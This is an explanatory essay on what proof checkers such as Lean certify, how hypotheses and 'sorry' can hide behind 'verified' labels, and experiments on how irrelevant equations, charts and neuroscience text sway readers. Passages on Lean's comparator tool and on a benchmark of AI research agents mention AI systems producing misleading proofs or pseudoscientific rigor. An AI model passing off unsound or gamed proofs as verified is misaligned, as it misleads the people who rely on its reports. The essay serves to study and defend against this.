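# Formal notation and "verified" labels as persuasion: how apparent rigor affects human judges

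## What does a proof checker certify, and what does it leave to the reader?

Formal notation expresses claims in symbols with fixed meanings, so that anyone who knows the rules can check the steps of an argument without judging its subject matter. Computers can apply the rules too, and authors now sometimes have a computer check their argument and report that their claim is "verified" or "proved". Readers who can't do the check themselves may still take an equation as a sign of careful work, or conclude that a claim is true because a machine has checked it. How far that trust is reasonable depends on what a formal check establishes, which is less than the word "verified" suggests.

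Take a short argument. Every bridge that passed inspection is safe. This bridge passed inspection. So this bridge is safe.

A *proof checker* is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows by fixed rules. Lean contains one. It is a *proof assistant*, software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs exactly enough for a machine to check them, and a Lean user could write the bridge argument like this:

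```lean
theorem bridge_safe (Bridge : Type) (Passed Safe : Bridge → Prop) (b : Bridge)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Passed x → Safe x) (h2 : Passed b) : Safe b :=
  h1 b h2
```

`Passed` and `Safe` stand for properties, `b` for the bridge, and `h1` and `h2` for the two premises. `Safe b` is the conclusion. The last line is the whole proof, which applies the general premise to this bridge. The checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the premises and accepts the theorem. It would still accept the theorem if the inspectors took bribes and half the bridges they passed were about to fall down, because the three lines would be the same.

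The conclusion that this bridge is safe also follows from the single premise that the bridge passed inspection and is safe. It follows even from two contradictory premises, that the bridge passed inspection and that it did not.

```lean
theorem bridge_safe_2 (Bridge : Type) (Passed Safe : Bridge → Prop) (b : Bridge)
    (h : Passed b ∧ Safe b) : Safe b :=
  h.2

theorem bridge_safe_3 (Bridge : Type) (Passed Safe : Bridge → Prop) (b : Bridge)
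    (h1 : Passed b) (h2 : ¬ Passed b) : Safe b :=
  absurd h1 h2
```

The checker accepts both.

### Valid, sound, circular, contradictory

It is right to accept them, because all three arguments are *valid*: in each one, the conclusion must be true if all the premises are true. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every toaster is made of gold, anything made of gold can travel through time, and so every toaster can travel through time. The argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, even though the premises are absurd.

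An argument is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are all true. No proof checker can test for soundness here, because a checker only manipulates symbols, and the truth of these premises depends on facts about bridges and their inspectors. The original bridge argument is sound only if every bridge that passed inspection is safe. If one of them is unsafe because of a cracked girder, the argument is unsound, but its conclusion that this particular bridge is safe may still be true.

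The word "sound" can cause confusion because logicians also apply it to a whole proof system, meaning that everything derivable in the system is valid. Toolmakers who promise a sound checker mean it in this sense. Their promise covers the rules of inference but not the truth of the user's premises.

The version with the single premise *begs the question*. It assumes, openly or in other words, the conclusion it is meant to establish, so it gives no reason to accept that conclusion to anyone who doubts it. A checker will still accept the argument, since every statement follows from itself. According to Fallacy Files' *Begging the Question*, all question-begging arguments are valid, and they are sound when their premises are true. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* classes begging the question as an epistemic fault rather than a logical one.

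The repetition is easy to spot in the bridge case but can be much harder to spot in other arguments. One of the encyclopedia's examples is the argument that capital punishment is wrong because it requires an act of murdering human beings. People agree that murder is wrong but dispute whether an execution counts as murder, and the premise assumes that it does. Formalizing the argument would not expose this assumption. The author would enter "capital punishment is murder" and "murder is wrong" as premises, and the checker would confirm that the conclusion follows.

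Ebert's *Question-Begging Arguments as Ones That Do Not Extend Knowledge* offers a formal criterion for telling the two sorts of valid argument apart. It proposes that an argument begs the question exactly when it could not possibly extend the knowledge of an idealized knower who is minimally competent and never fails. Similar reasoning suggests that even the original bridge argument can beg the question, depending on why people believe its general premise. If engineers believe it because they understand how inspections detect faults, they can use it to learn about a bridge they have never seen. If they believe it only because a survey team checked every bridge that had passed, including this one, and found each of them safe, then anyone who holds the premise on that ground has already learned the conclusion. The formal text is the same in both cases, since a proof does not record how people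 came to believe its premises.

The last version is a *proof from contradictory premises*. An argument is valid if no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Contradictory premises can't both be true, so an argument from them is always valid but never sound. Classical logic and most of its standard alternatives, though not paraconsistent logics, allow anything to follow from a contradiction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) explains. Lean's logic also allows this. *Axioms*, the chapter on assumptions in Lean's reference manual, postulates a false statement and proves from it, in one line, that 2 = 5.

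Contradictions among serious premises are usually harder to see, as an example in the same chapter shows. In some programming languages, a function that rearranges lists of any type cannot depend on what the elements are, so transforming the elements before applying the function gives the same result as transforming them afterwards. Wadler turned this into a well-known reasoning technique in 1989. The principle is respectable, but adding it to Lean as an axiom creates a contradiction. Lean's standard axioms let a user define a function that empties a list if its elements are natural numbers and leaves every other list alone. That function violates the principle, so a user can then prove a contradiction, and from it any theorem. Lean gives no warning when the axiom is added, because, as its developers state, it cannot check whether new axioms are consistent.

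### What Lean checks, and the list of axioms

Lean checks proofs with its *kernel*, a minimal component whose only job, according to Lean's developers, is to check proof terms (complete proofs written in Lean's core language). People rarely write these terms by hand. Instead, they use *tactics*, programs that construct the terms for them. A bug in a tactic does not endanger the result, because the kernel still checks the term the tactic produces. According to the textbook for Lean, every inference and every step of a calculation must be traced back to earlier definitions and theorems, and ultimately to basic axioms and rules. A reader who trusts the kernel therefore doesn't need to worry about slips in the reasoning, however long the proof is.

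An *axiom* in Lean is a statement that the user postulates without proof. Lean comes with three that ordinary mathematics relies on, which *Axioms and Computation* explains. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Mathematicians often group related objects and treat them as one, and the second axiom makes those objects equal after the grouping. The third is a choice principle, which supplies an object of a given type when all we know is that one exists. Users may also add any other axioms they like.

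In Lean, the command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom the theorem's proof depends on, including those used by other theorems it relies on. Other proof assistants can do the same, as Coq does with `Print Assumptions` (Palmskog, 2019). If the two premises of the bridge argument had been declared as axioms named `passed_are_safe` and `this_passed`, both names would appear in the output. Users can also store the expected list alongside the theorem, so that Lean raises an error if a later change to a library introduces another axiom.

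`#print axioms` does not list a theorem's hypotheses, and this omission matters a good deal for persuasion. The three bridge theorems above state their premises as hypotheses, so the list does not show them. In *What lean can't do*, a beginner's question on a Lean discussion forum, Young (2022) asked whether Lean's design ensures that a proposition obtained in it is correct. Another user, Yakov Pechersky, answered with a lemma that takes 1 = 2 as a hypothesis and concludes that 3 = 4. Lean accepted it and reported no axioms. When he instead stated 1 = 2 as a separate lemma and left its proof blank, the report showed the blank. An argument with a clean axiom list can therefore still assume something false, contradictory, or identical to its conclusion, and one has to read the theorem's statement to find out whether it does.

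The list of axioms has two smaller limits. It gives only their names, and an author can name an axiom anything. It also describes only one proof of the theorem. *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026) explains that the command examines the written proof and not its logical content. A different proof of the same theorem might need fewer axioms.

Lean has its own verified label, meaning a mark or wording that indicates a claim has passed a formal check. Blue double check marks appear in the editor beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. According to Lean's manual, they appear even if the theorem depends on an earlier one whose proof is incomplete because its author wrote `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing argument. The axiom list shows this gap as `sorryAx`, but the check marks look the same with or without it.

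The developers describe stricter procedures for readers with more at stake. They distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead, and they put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. For that group they recommend a tool called comparator. The reader writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel, and checks that it proves the statement in that file. According to Lean's package registry, comparator can now also run a second kernel, so a bug in one kernel need not let an invalid proof through. Even under this "gold standard", the developers say, the reader must still assume that the statement itself contains no human error or misleading presentation. A formal statement can differ in meaning from the prose that describes it, and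 the developers treat what a theorem says as a separate question from whether its proof is valid.

### How much certainty gets through a valid argument

Most premises that people argue about are neither known to be true nor known to be false. They are likely, to some degree, and a valid argument passes on some of that likelihood. The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how much. Call the *uncertainty* of a statement the probability that it is false, so that u(A) = 1 − p(A). For any valid argument with premises A₁ to Aₙ and conclusion C,

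u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ).

The conclusion of a valid argument can be no more uncertain than the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Suppes with first proving this in 1966 and Adams with developing the idea.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, uses a matchbox to prove that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The box has length 1, and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8 represent two premises with those probabilities. End to end the matches would measure 1.7, so when both lie lengthwise in the box they must overlap by at least 0.7. The overlap is the probability that both premises are true, so the uncertainty of the pair is at most 0.3, the sum of the separate uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2. The same reasoning extends to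 any number of premises, one at a time. Whenever all the premises of a valid argument are true, the conclusion is true as well, so it is at least as probable as the premises taken together.

If a valid argument has four premises, each with probability 0.9, their uncertainties add up to 0.4, so the conclusion is guaranteed a probability of only 0.6. If the premises are independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, which is only slightly higher. If each premise has probability 0.7, the uncertainties add up to 1.2, so the conclusion is not guaranteed any probability above zero. Many people would readily accept each of those four premises in conversation.

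These are worst cases, but they can occur. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, show that if an argument's premises are consistent and all of them are needed, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion exactly as uncertain as the sum of the premises' uncertainties allows, or gives it probability zero if the sum exceeds 1. This happens when the premises are false on different occasions, as far as possible, so that their chances of being false add up, and the conclusion is false on all of those occasions. Assuming that the premises are independent removes the worst cases, but Adams and Levine point out that independence is itself an inductive assumption about the world. An argument whose force depends on it relies on something that its deductive form does not show. They call some arguments of this sort "deceptively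 deductive".

The number of premises matters as much as their quality. Edgington illustrates this with the lottery paradox. Each of a million tickets will almost certainly lose, and from those million premises it follows validly that no ticket will win, which is almost certainly false. A long formal derivation from thirty separate assumptions may look more impressive than one from three, but if it needs all thirty and the assumptions in both are about equally doubtful, it guarantees much less.

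Redundancy among the premises helps, however. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people report that they are Democrats. The conclusion "exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on every report, whereas "at least 600 are Democrats" fails only if at least 30 of the 629 are wrong. Adams's refined version of the bound gives less weight to premises that the argument could spare. Suppose that each report has a one per cent chance of being wrong. For "exactly 629", these chances add up to 10, so the bound guarantees nothing. For "at least 600", the weighted sum is 629 × 0.01 ÷ 30, or about 0.21, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.79, whether or not the errors are independent.

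The bound also distinguishes the three bridge arguments, which the checker treated alike. The uncertainties of "this bridge passed" and "this bridge did not pass" add up to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about the contradictory version's conclusion, whatever anyone believes about inspections. In the question-begging version, the premise contains the conclusion and can be no more probable than it, so a reader ends up with at most the confidence he or she already had in the bridge. Only the original version can give a reader confidence that doesn't depend on already believing the conclusion, and only as much as its two premises support.

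A conclusion may be more probable, on other grounds, than the argument for it guarantees. Suppose 10,000 bridges passed inspection and one of them is unsafe. The premise that every bridge that passed is safe is then false, so an argument that relies on it gives no support to the conclusion that a particular bridge is safe. Yet a bridge picked at random from the 10,000 is safe with probability 0.9999. A reader who finds a false premise in a verified argument has removed that argument's support for its conclusion but has not shown that the conclusion is false.

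### Three things that can look like rigor

The encyclopedia's entry on fallacies uses a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it really is. Formal presentation can create that impression in several ways, which are easy to confuse because they all superficially resemble mathematics.

Some texts include an equation that no step of the reasoning uses, so deleting it would leave the argument exactly as strong. A proof checker can't help here because there is no derivation to check. Experiments can measure the equation's effect on readers fairly directly. A researcher gives some readers the text with the equation and others the text without it, and any difference in their ratings is due to the equation.

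A real derivation from disputed premises is different, because deleting the formal part of the bridge argument would lose the assurance that the conclusion follows. Readers are right to give credit for that assurance, and they go wrong only if they extend the credit to the conclusion while the premises remain in doubt. This makes the mistake harder to measure. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of four premises and 0.9 to the conclusion is not contradicting themselves, since they may have other reasons to believe the conclusion. A good experiment would also have to ask people about the premises, then test whether learning that the argument is valid raises their confidence in the conclusion more than the argument can justify. Cases in which people relied on a correct proof and one of its assumptions failed are also evidence, though less controlled.

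Sometimes the reader sees a "verified" label without a derivation and has to take someone's word for it. The label might mean that a comparator was run on a statement someone had read carefully, that blue check marks appeared above a theorem that depends on a `sorry`, or only that a marketing department chose the word. The reader can't tell which. The important question is whether people *over-trust* such labels, that is, rely on them more than their reliability warrants. Answering it requires studies of how people respond when they learn that a machine has checked something, ideally with a machine that is sometimes wrong, because an experiment with a stray equation doesn't test this.

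## Does an irrelevant equation make research look better?

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate research from 0 to 100. On average, they gave 4.7 points more to research whose summary ended with an equation from an unrelated paper. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career, and it seemed to him that people there sometimes used equations to make a paper look more impressive. Mathematicians had complained about this for decades, mostly with anecdotes.

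### The complaint

*Mathematics as Propaganda* (Koblitz, 1981) begins with an equation shown on the *Tonight Show*, an American talk show. The guest, Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb* and campaigned for population control, wrote D = N × I on a piece of cardboard. D is the total damage to the environment, N is the number of people, and I is each person's effect on the environment. He concluded that nobody could control pollution while the population kept growing. The host, Johnny Carson, scratched his head and said something to the effect that he had never understood much mathematics but it all looked quite impressive.

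The mathematician Neal Koblitz asks whether the president of a chemical company has the same I as everyone else. Ehrlich could have answered that I is an average, which would make the equation true by definition. But it would support reducing I just as well as reducing N, so it gives no reason to prefer population control.

Koblitz's more serious example comes from a 1968 book by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. Huntington divided social mobilization by economic development to get social frustration, frustration by mobility opportunities to get political participation, and participation by political institutionalization to get political instability. Koblitz complains that Huntington never explained in what sense these were equations, and probably no one could measure the quantities. If they are equations, then by school algebra social mobilization equals economic development times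 mobility opportunities times political institutionalization times political instability. When an acquaintance of Koblitz's made this sort of criticism in a seminar on historical method, the professors and the other students objected, and some had trouble following the algebra.

The economist Herbert Simon thought Koblitz was unfair to social scientists. In *Unclad emperors*, Simon (1988) replied that much reasoning about quantities, even in the natural sciences, relies only on their order, meaning whether there is more or less of something. Read this way, Huntington's first equation means that frustration rises with mobilization and falls with development, which is a sensible enough claim. But the multiplication then has no meaning, and the equation adds nothing to the claim in words. In *The Authority of the Incomprehensible*, Mazur (2014) describes finding many such equations in tax journals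 with his father-in-law, a tax lawyer. Mazur compares them to translating one's own sentence into Spanish and then presenting the translation as a further argument.

Koblitz claims that formulas give an argument weight with an audience whether or not they are relevant, and that people need more knowledge and self-confidence to challenge an argument that contains them. His evidence for both claims is a handful of cases that he chose himself.

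The physicist Alan Sokal tried something closer to a test in 1996. He sent an article full of nonsense about quantum gravity to *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, which published it. The article linked the axiom of equality in set theory, which only states when two sets are identical, to equality in feminist politics. In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, Sokal calls the hoax an "admittedly uncontrolled" experiment. He had also flattered the editors' political views, and he believed they liked the article because they liked its conclusion. Nobody sent a second journal the same article without the physics and mathematics, so we can't tell how much they helped get it published.

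### Eriksson's experiment

Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market where people do small tasks for pay. His advertisement asked for users with a postgraduate degree and experience reading research reports, and offered 50 cents for about five minutes' work. Of the participants, 88% reported a master's degree and 12% a PhD.

Each participant read two abstracts, the short summaries that open research papers. Both came from well-cited papers in good journals. One described a study of whether the Meriam, a people of the Torres Strait, share food as insurance against lean times. The other described an experiment in which matched pairs of people applied for real jobs, to find out how a criminal record affects the prospects of black and white applicants. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random, so that each abstract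 carried it for half of the participants. The sentence stated that a mathematical model "is developed to describe sequential effects", and gave the model in brackets:

TPP = T₀ − fT₀d_f² − fT_Pd_f

He had adapted it from a 1984 paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentions sequential effects or anything else the symbols could reasonably stand for.

For each participant, Eriksson subtracted the rating of the untouched abstract from the rating of the abstract with the equation. The design cancels out any difference in quality between the two abstracts. If everyone preferred the abstract about criminal records by 10 points, the result would be 10 points too high for the half who saw the equation in that abstract and 10 points too low for the other half.

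The table gives his results by field of degree. The last two columns are calculated from his figures. One is the mean divided by the standard deviation (how much participants differed from one another), and the other is a 95% confidence interval for the mean.

| Field of degree | Participants | Mean advantage | Standard deviation | Mean ÷ standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
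| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | 19.2 | −0.07 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | 16.0 | 0.19 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 21.2 | 0.31 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 23.3 | 0.60 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 21.0 | 0.22 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The overall effect is small. If the differences followed a bell curve, a ratio of 0.22 would mean that about 59% of people rated the abstract with the equation higher, compared with 50% if the equation had no effect. For the "other" group, the figure would be about 73%. (These ratios use the spread of the difference between two ratings, so they aren't directly comparable with effect sizes from studies in which each person rates one text.) A few points could still matter to a conference choosing between abstracts of nearly equal merit, which is the situation Eriksson described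 to his participants.

The overall average also depends heavily on who took part. The 31 people in the "other" group made up less than a sixth of the sample but contributed nearly half of the total advantage. Without them, the average falls to about 3 points, which is borderline statistically significant. A sample with more engineers and fewer teachers would presumably have produced a smaller average.

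Participants who had read more than 100 research reports showed the effect at least as strongly as those who had read 10 to 100. This counts against the idea that only novices are swayed by an irrelevant equation, though someone can read many reports in a field such as education without ever having to work through an equation.

### Credit for the equation, or for the work?

The added sentence included both an equation and a claim that the researchers had developed a mathematical model, which implied more work than the original abstract described. A reader might give a few extra points for that apparent work without being in awe of mathematics.

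Readers of the linguistics blog Language Log raised this possibility soon after the paper appeared, in comments on the post *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames*. One attributed the effect to the word "model". Another pointed out that abstracts in some fields deliberately promise a surprising result without explaining how the authors reached it. Readers usually assume that referees have checked the full paper, so they might fairly think that such a model would be impressive if the authors had managed it. The same commenter added that this equation was odd enough to make a careful reader suspicious. A third noted that the equation was not meaningless in itself, and that participants who saw only the abstract could hardly know that "sequential effects" was a term from another field.

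The extra length may have helped too. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers lengthened reviews of scientific papers without adding anything useful. The longer versions received an average quality score of 4.29, against 3.73 for the originals. The experiment used reviews rather than abstracts and added much more than one sentence, but given its result, we can't safely assume that a filler sentence without any mathematics would have had no effect.

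Eriksson's participants with degrees in mathematics, science or technology provide some evidence against both explanations. They read the same sentence, with the same length and apparent work, but on average gave it no credit. However, they may have given credit for the apparent work and then taken it away because they could see that the equation didn't belong. We would also expect an average near zero in that case.

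Two more versions of the abstracts would have separated these explanations. One would add a sentence that mentions a mathematical model but gives no equation. The other would add a sentence of the same length about extra work that doesn't involve mathematics. If the equation itself impresses people, the original sentence should raise ratings more than either of these. Eriksson compared the original sentence only with no added sentence, so his result shows that the sentence raised ratings but not which part of it did.

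### What the differences between fields can support

Eriksson found that the effect differed between fields (p = .006). He suggested that people without mathematical skills find it hard to evaluate meaningless mathematics critically, but pointed out that he had not tested this. He could assign the equation at random but not the degrees, and people who choose physics differ from people who choose history in many ways besides the mathematics they later learn. They are also used to different kinds of papers. He asked for future research on whether more mathematical training reduces the effect when everything else is equal.

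Eriksson's categories were broad. An economist and a literary scholar would both have ticked "humanities or social science", though they have probably seen very different amounts of algebra. He also had to rely on participants' own reports of their degrees, and anyone without a degree had a small financial reason to claim one.

It is easy to read too much into the results for the smaller groups, such as medicine. Eriksson's abstract states that the effect "was not found" among participants with medical degrees, whereas *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013), a post on the political science site Good Authority, reported that they were more impressed by the equation. Only 16 participants had medical degrees, and neither source makes clear how little such a small group can establish. The interval for their effect runs from −5.5 to 11.5 points, which includes both zero and the 6.6 points found in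 the humanities and social sciences.

The result for mathematics, science and technology is firmer, but it concerns an equation that people with the right background could recognize as out of place. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) reports that an experienced researcher told one of its authors, then a doctoral student, that a paper needed more equations because they tend to convince reviewers of technical depth, even when they are hard to decipher. Those reviewers work in a mathematical field, so if the advice was right, technical training protects people better against an obviously misplaced equation than against one that is on topic but adds nothing. This is only an anecdote, but Eriksson's experiment gives no reason to reject it.

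Participants also never said whether they believed the findings. They rated the research's quality, importance and interest, but Eriksson reports no results for the last two. Someone could give a study a few more points for an equation without becoming any more confident that a criminal record makes it harder to find a job. Participants didn't have to object to the research in front of other people either, so the experiment bears on Koblitz's claim that formulas add weight but not on his claim that they intimidate critics. Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, read the paper as saying that irrelevant mathematics can sometimes impress readers who don't understand it. He did not think it showed that this matters much to how the public takes up science, and the data don't support a stronger conclusion than his.

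### Replications and related evidence

Searches of the web, preprints and the medical literature, covering work up to 2026, found no direct replication of Eriksson's experiment and no later experiment that adds an equation to a text and measures how human readers respond. The searches were not exhaustive, especially for studies with formal proofs or logical symbols, so such work may exist. As far as these searches show, the evidence for the nonsense math effect comes from a single experiment with one added sentence, two abstracts and 200 participants. Good Authority called the study "at best a pilot study" for conclusions about academia, and wanted it repeated with scholars who judge work in their own area.

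The wording of an abstract can change how good a study looks. In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, participants rated abstracts higher when the text reported a statistical relationship without making clear whether it was causal. The advantage over plainly causal wording was 0.34 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale in a preregistered analysis. Readers may have had a sound reason for this preference, since the vaguer wording claims less.

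Equations don't seem to help a paper get cited. Scientific American reported that Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson examined 649 papers on ecology and evolution from 1998 and found that other scholars had cited those with many equations per page less often. In the newspaper Dawn, Fawcett worried that biologists would never run the experiments needed to test a theory if its presentation put them off. Physics World's *Do physicists avoid reading papers with lots of equations?* (2016) describes a similar conclusion about physics, which some physicists dispute. Highly mathematical papers may have fewer potential readers, so the equations may not be the cause of the lower citation counts. Either way, the findings are compatible with Eriksson's, because a participant could award points to an equation in seconds without understanding it, while a biologist has to read a mathematical paper to build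 on it.

More recently, *PseudoBench* (2026), a test of how far AI research agents produce pseudoscience, included formulas in its measure of persuasiveness. Reports receive 1 to 5 points for how rigorous variables, formulas and derivations make the central claim appear. The score does not measure whether people find the claim more believable as a result. Testing that would take an experiment with human readers. Eriksson's design would be a reasonable starting point, with the missing control sentences and a question about belief added.

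## Does the effect extend to other scientific trappings and to expert readers?

Eriksson tested a single equation. Other researchers have added bar charts, a chemical formula, pictures of brains and sentences about brain scans to texts that didn't need them, and several of these experiments have since been repeated in large studies. Irrelevant sentences about the brain make explanations more satisfying to most readers. Charts and brain pictures have had little or no persuasive effect in the replications. The chemical formula is probably the closest to an equation, but there is little evidence about its effect.

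### Charts and a chemical formula

Aner Tal and Brian Wansink, of Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab, published three experiments in 2014 under the title *Blinded with science*. Tal described them for lawyers and trial consultants in *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015). In the first, 61 people on Mechanical Turk read that a new drug had reduced the occurrence of the common cold from 87% to 47%. Half of them also saw a bar chart of the two numbers. People who saw the chart rated the drug's effectiveness at 6.83 on a nine-point scale, against 6.12 for the others. Asked whether the drug would reduce illness, 97% of the chart group said yes, compared with 68% of the group without a chart. The groups were small, so this second gap reflects ten of 31 people answering no without the chart and one of 29 with it.

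The second experiment used 56 Cornell students and a weaker drug, which reduced colds from 83 to 63 percent. Belief that the drug worked averaged 5.75 with a chart and 4.66 without. The chart had a larger effect on students who agreed strongly with the statement "I believe in science", so Tal concluded that charts gain credibility from their association with science.

In the third experiment, 57 visitors to a shopping mall read about an anti-inflammatory drug, and some also saw its chemical formula. Those who saw the formula expected the drug to work for 5.9 hours, compared with 3.8 hours for the others, according to FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science* (2014). Tal reports p = .05. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from his test statistic, runs from about zero to a little over four hours.

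The chart may have made the claim more persuasive by helping people see how large the drug's effect is. Dragicevic and Jansen set out to test this explanation in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*. Someone who believes a claim more because they understand the evidence better is responding to the evidence, and we shouldn't count that as being dazzled by science. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule out better understanding by asking the students, about half an hour later, to recall the percentage by which the drug reduced illness. The chart made no clear difference. But a student can remember the number twenty without understanding what it implies, and the sample was too small to settle even whether the chart improved recall. Dragicevic and Jansen calculated that the chart could have lowered the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points or raised it by 30.

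Dragicevic and Jansen ran the first experiment again once and the second three times, with 623 participants in all. They added a better test of understanding. Participants had to imagine 20 people who would catch a cold without the drug, and estimate how many would still catch it with the drug. (The best answer was 11 for the stronger drug and 15 for the weaker one.)

None of the four replications found that the chart persuaded people. In the first, 90% of participants without a chart believed that the drug reduced illness, compared with 87% of those with one. In the fourth, which recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk as Tal and Wansink's first experiment had, the chart made people less convinced. Across all four combined, the chart probably improved understanding slightly and very likely reduced belief. In the fourth replication, people who believed in science more also believed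 in the drug more, but this relationship was about equally strong with and without the chart, so it doesn't support Tal's explanation.

Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain why their results differed from the original ones. The results differed most among people who saw no chart. This group rated the drug 4.7 out of 9 on average in the second original experiment, but 6.5 in the first replication of that experiment. If Tal and Wansink happened to recruit an unusually sceptical comparison group, an ineffective chart would have looked persuasive. Dragicevic and Jansen suggest that the negative effect in the fourth replication may have occurred because the bar labelled "Control" reminded people that the figures came from a clinical trial and should be treated with some caution.

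They did not retest the chemical formula, because they were interested in charts. Their results leave open whether a formula persuades people, and their rival explanation doesn't easily apply to formulas, since few shoppers could work out from a molecular formula how long a drug lasts. Shoppers might still have taken the formula as a sign that the drug was a definite, well-studied compound, and giving some credit for that isn't absurd. The formula experiment had 57 participants and a result at the edge of statistical significance, so it provides little more than a reason to test formulas again.

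Wansink's record is another reason for caution. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Food science researcher Brian Wansink faces two more retractions* (2018) reported that 15 of his papers had been retracted by that October, shortly after a university investigation found "problematic statistical techniques" and he submitted his resignation. *Blinded with science* had not been retracted when Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* (2018) checked that March. Tal told the magazine that he had designed, run and analyzed the study himself, and that another researcher had independently analyzed one of its datasets and found the same results. Discover checked before the later retractions, so its article doesn't establish the paper's status after them. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists only one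 attempt, by Dragicevic and Jansen, and marks it as failed.

The test with 623 new participants is a stronger reason to doubt the chart result than anything about the co-author. The formula result has had no such test, so the reliability of the original work matters more for that result.

### Sentences about the brain

The experiments on neuroscience began with a 2008 paper by Deena Weisberg and four colleagues, *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*. They gave people descriptions of 18 psychological findings, each with an explanation to rate. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. Either kind could also include irrelevant information about the brain.

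One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble adopting someone else's point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge others' knowledge than when they judge their own. The added neuroscience was a claim, based on brain scans, that the curse happens because of frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. That gives a rough location in the brain but doesn't explain why people misjudge what others know.

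The bad explanations were circular. Non-experts in the 2008 study generally noticed that they were worse, but rated them higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience. Adding it to the good explanations raised ratings much less.

Replications and a meta-analysis support this result. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the bad-explanation part of the experiment five times with about 800 people. When their data were combined with the original data, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.23 to 0.57). More recently, Bennett and McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild but highly significant effect. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) cite this finding alongside their own replication in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience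 explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. The pooled effect was stronger when researchers asked how satisfying an explanation was than when they asked how convincing it was or had mock jurors reach a verdict.

The original neuroscience explanations were also longer than the others. To test whether length mattered, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, wrote long and short versions of each explanation, with and without neuroscience. They lengthened the versions without neuroscience by adding superfluous wording about psychology. On a scale from −3 to 3, explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without averaged 0.11. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Neuroscience raised ratings independently of length, but extra length raised them by almost exactly as much. Eriksson's experiment has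 the same problem, so some of its effect may also have come from length.

The same paper reports two more experiments. In one, people chose between a good explanation and a bad one, and generally chose the good one except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. The other compared technical terms with simple references to the brain and found no difference, so readers seem to have responded to the mention of the brain rather than to difficult vocabulary.

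The effect also varies considerably between texts. In the 2015 length experiment, Weisberg and her colleagues used four findings, and neuroscience made little difference for one whose irrelevant material was in a separate sentence. They suggest that this made the irrelevance easier to see. But Eriksson's equation was also in a separate sentence, and Väth and colleagues, who always separated the neuroscience in this way, still found an effect on less expert readers, so the separation can't be a complete defence. They also found that ratings varied between their 18 findings about as much as between good and bad explanations.

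Their classroom experiment shows how misleading results from a single text can be. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Irrelevant neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one. This is nearly the opposite of the usual result, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students. Eriksson used only one equation and two abstracts, so other texts might have shown a much larger effect or none.

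### Why pictures did less than text

In the same year as the first neuroscience experiment, McCabe and Castel reported that people found the arguments in articles about the brain more credible when the articles included a brain image. Their finding became famous, partly because lawyers had begun to use brain scans in court. Michael and colleagues wanted to build on it but had trouble reproducing it, and they eventually ran ten replications with 1,971 people. Participants read a news article claiming that brain scans can detect criminals, either with or without a picture of activity in the frontal lobes. They then said how much they agreed that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector.

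Combining the results with McCabe and Castel's data gives an estimated effect of the picture of 0.07 points on a four-point scale, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. McCabe and Castel had found 0.26. The new estimate is about a tenth of a standard deviation across participants, whereas the effect of neuroscience text in the same paper is about four tenths.

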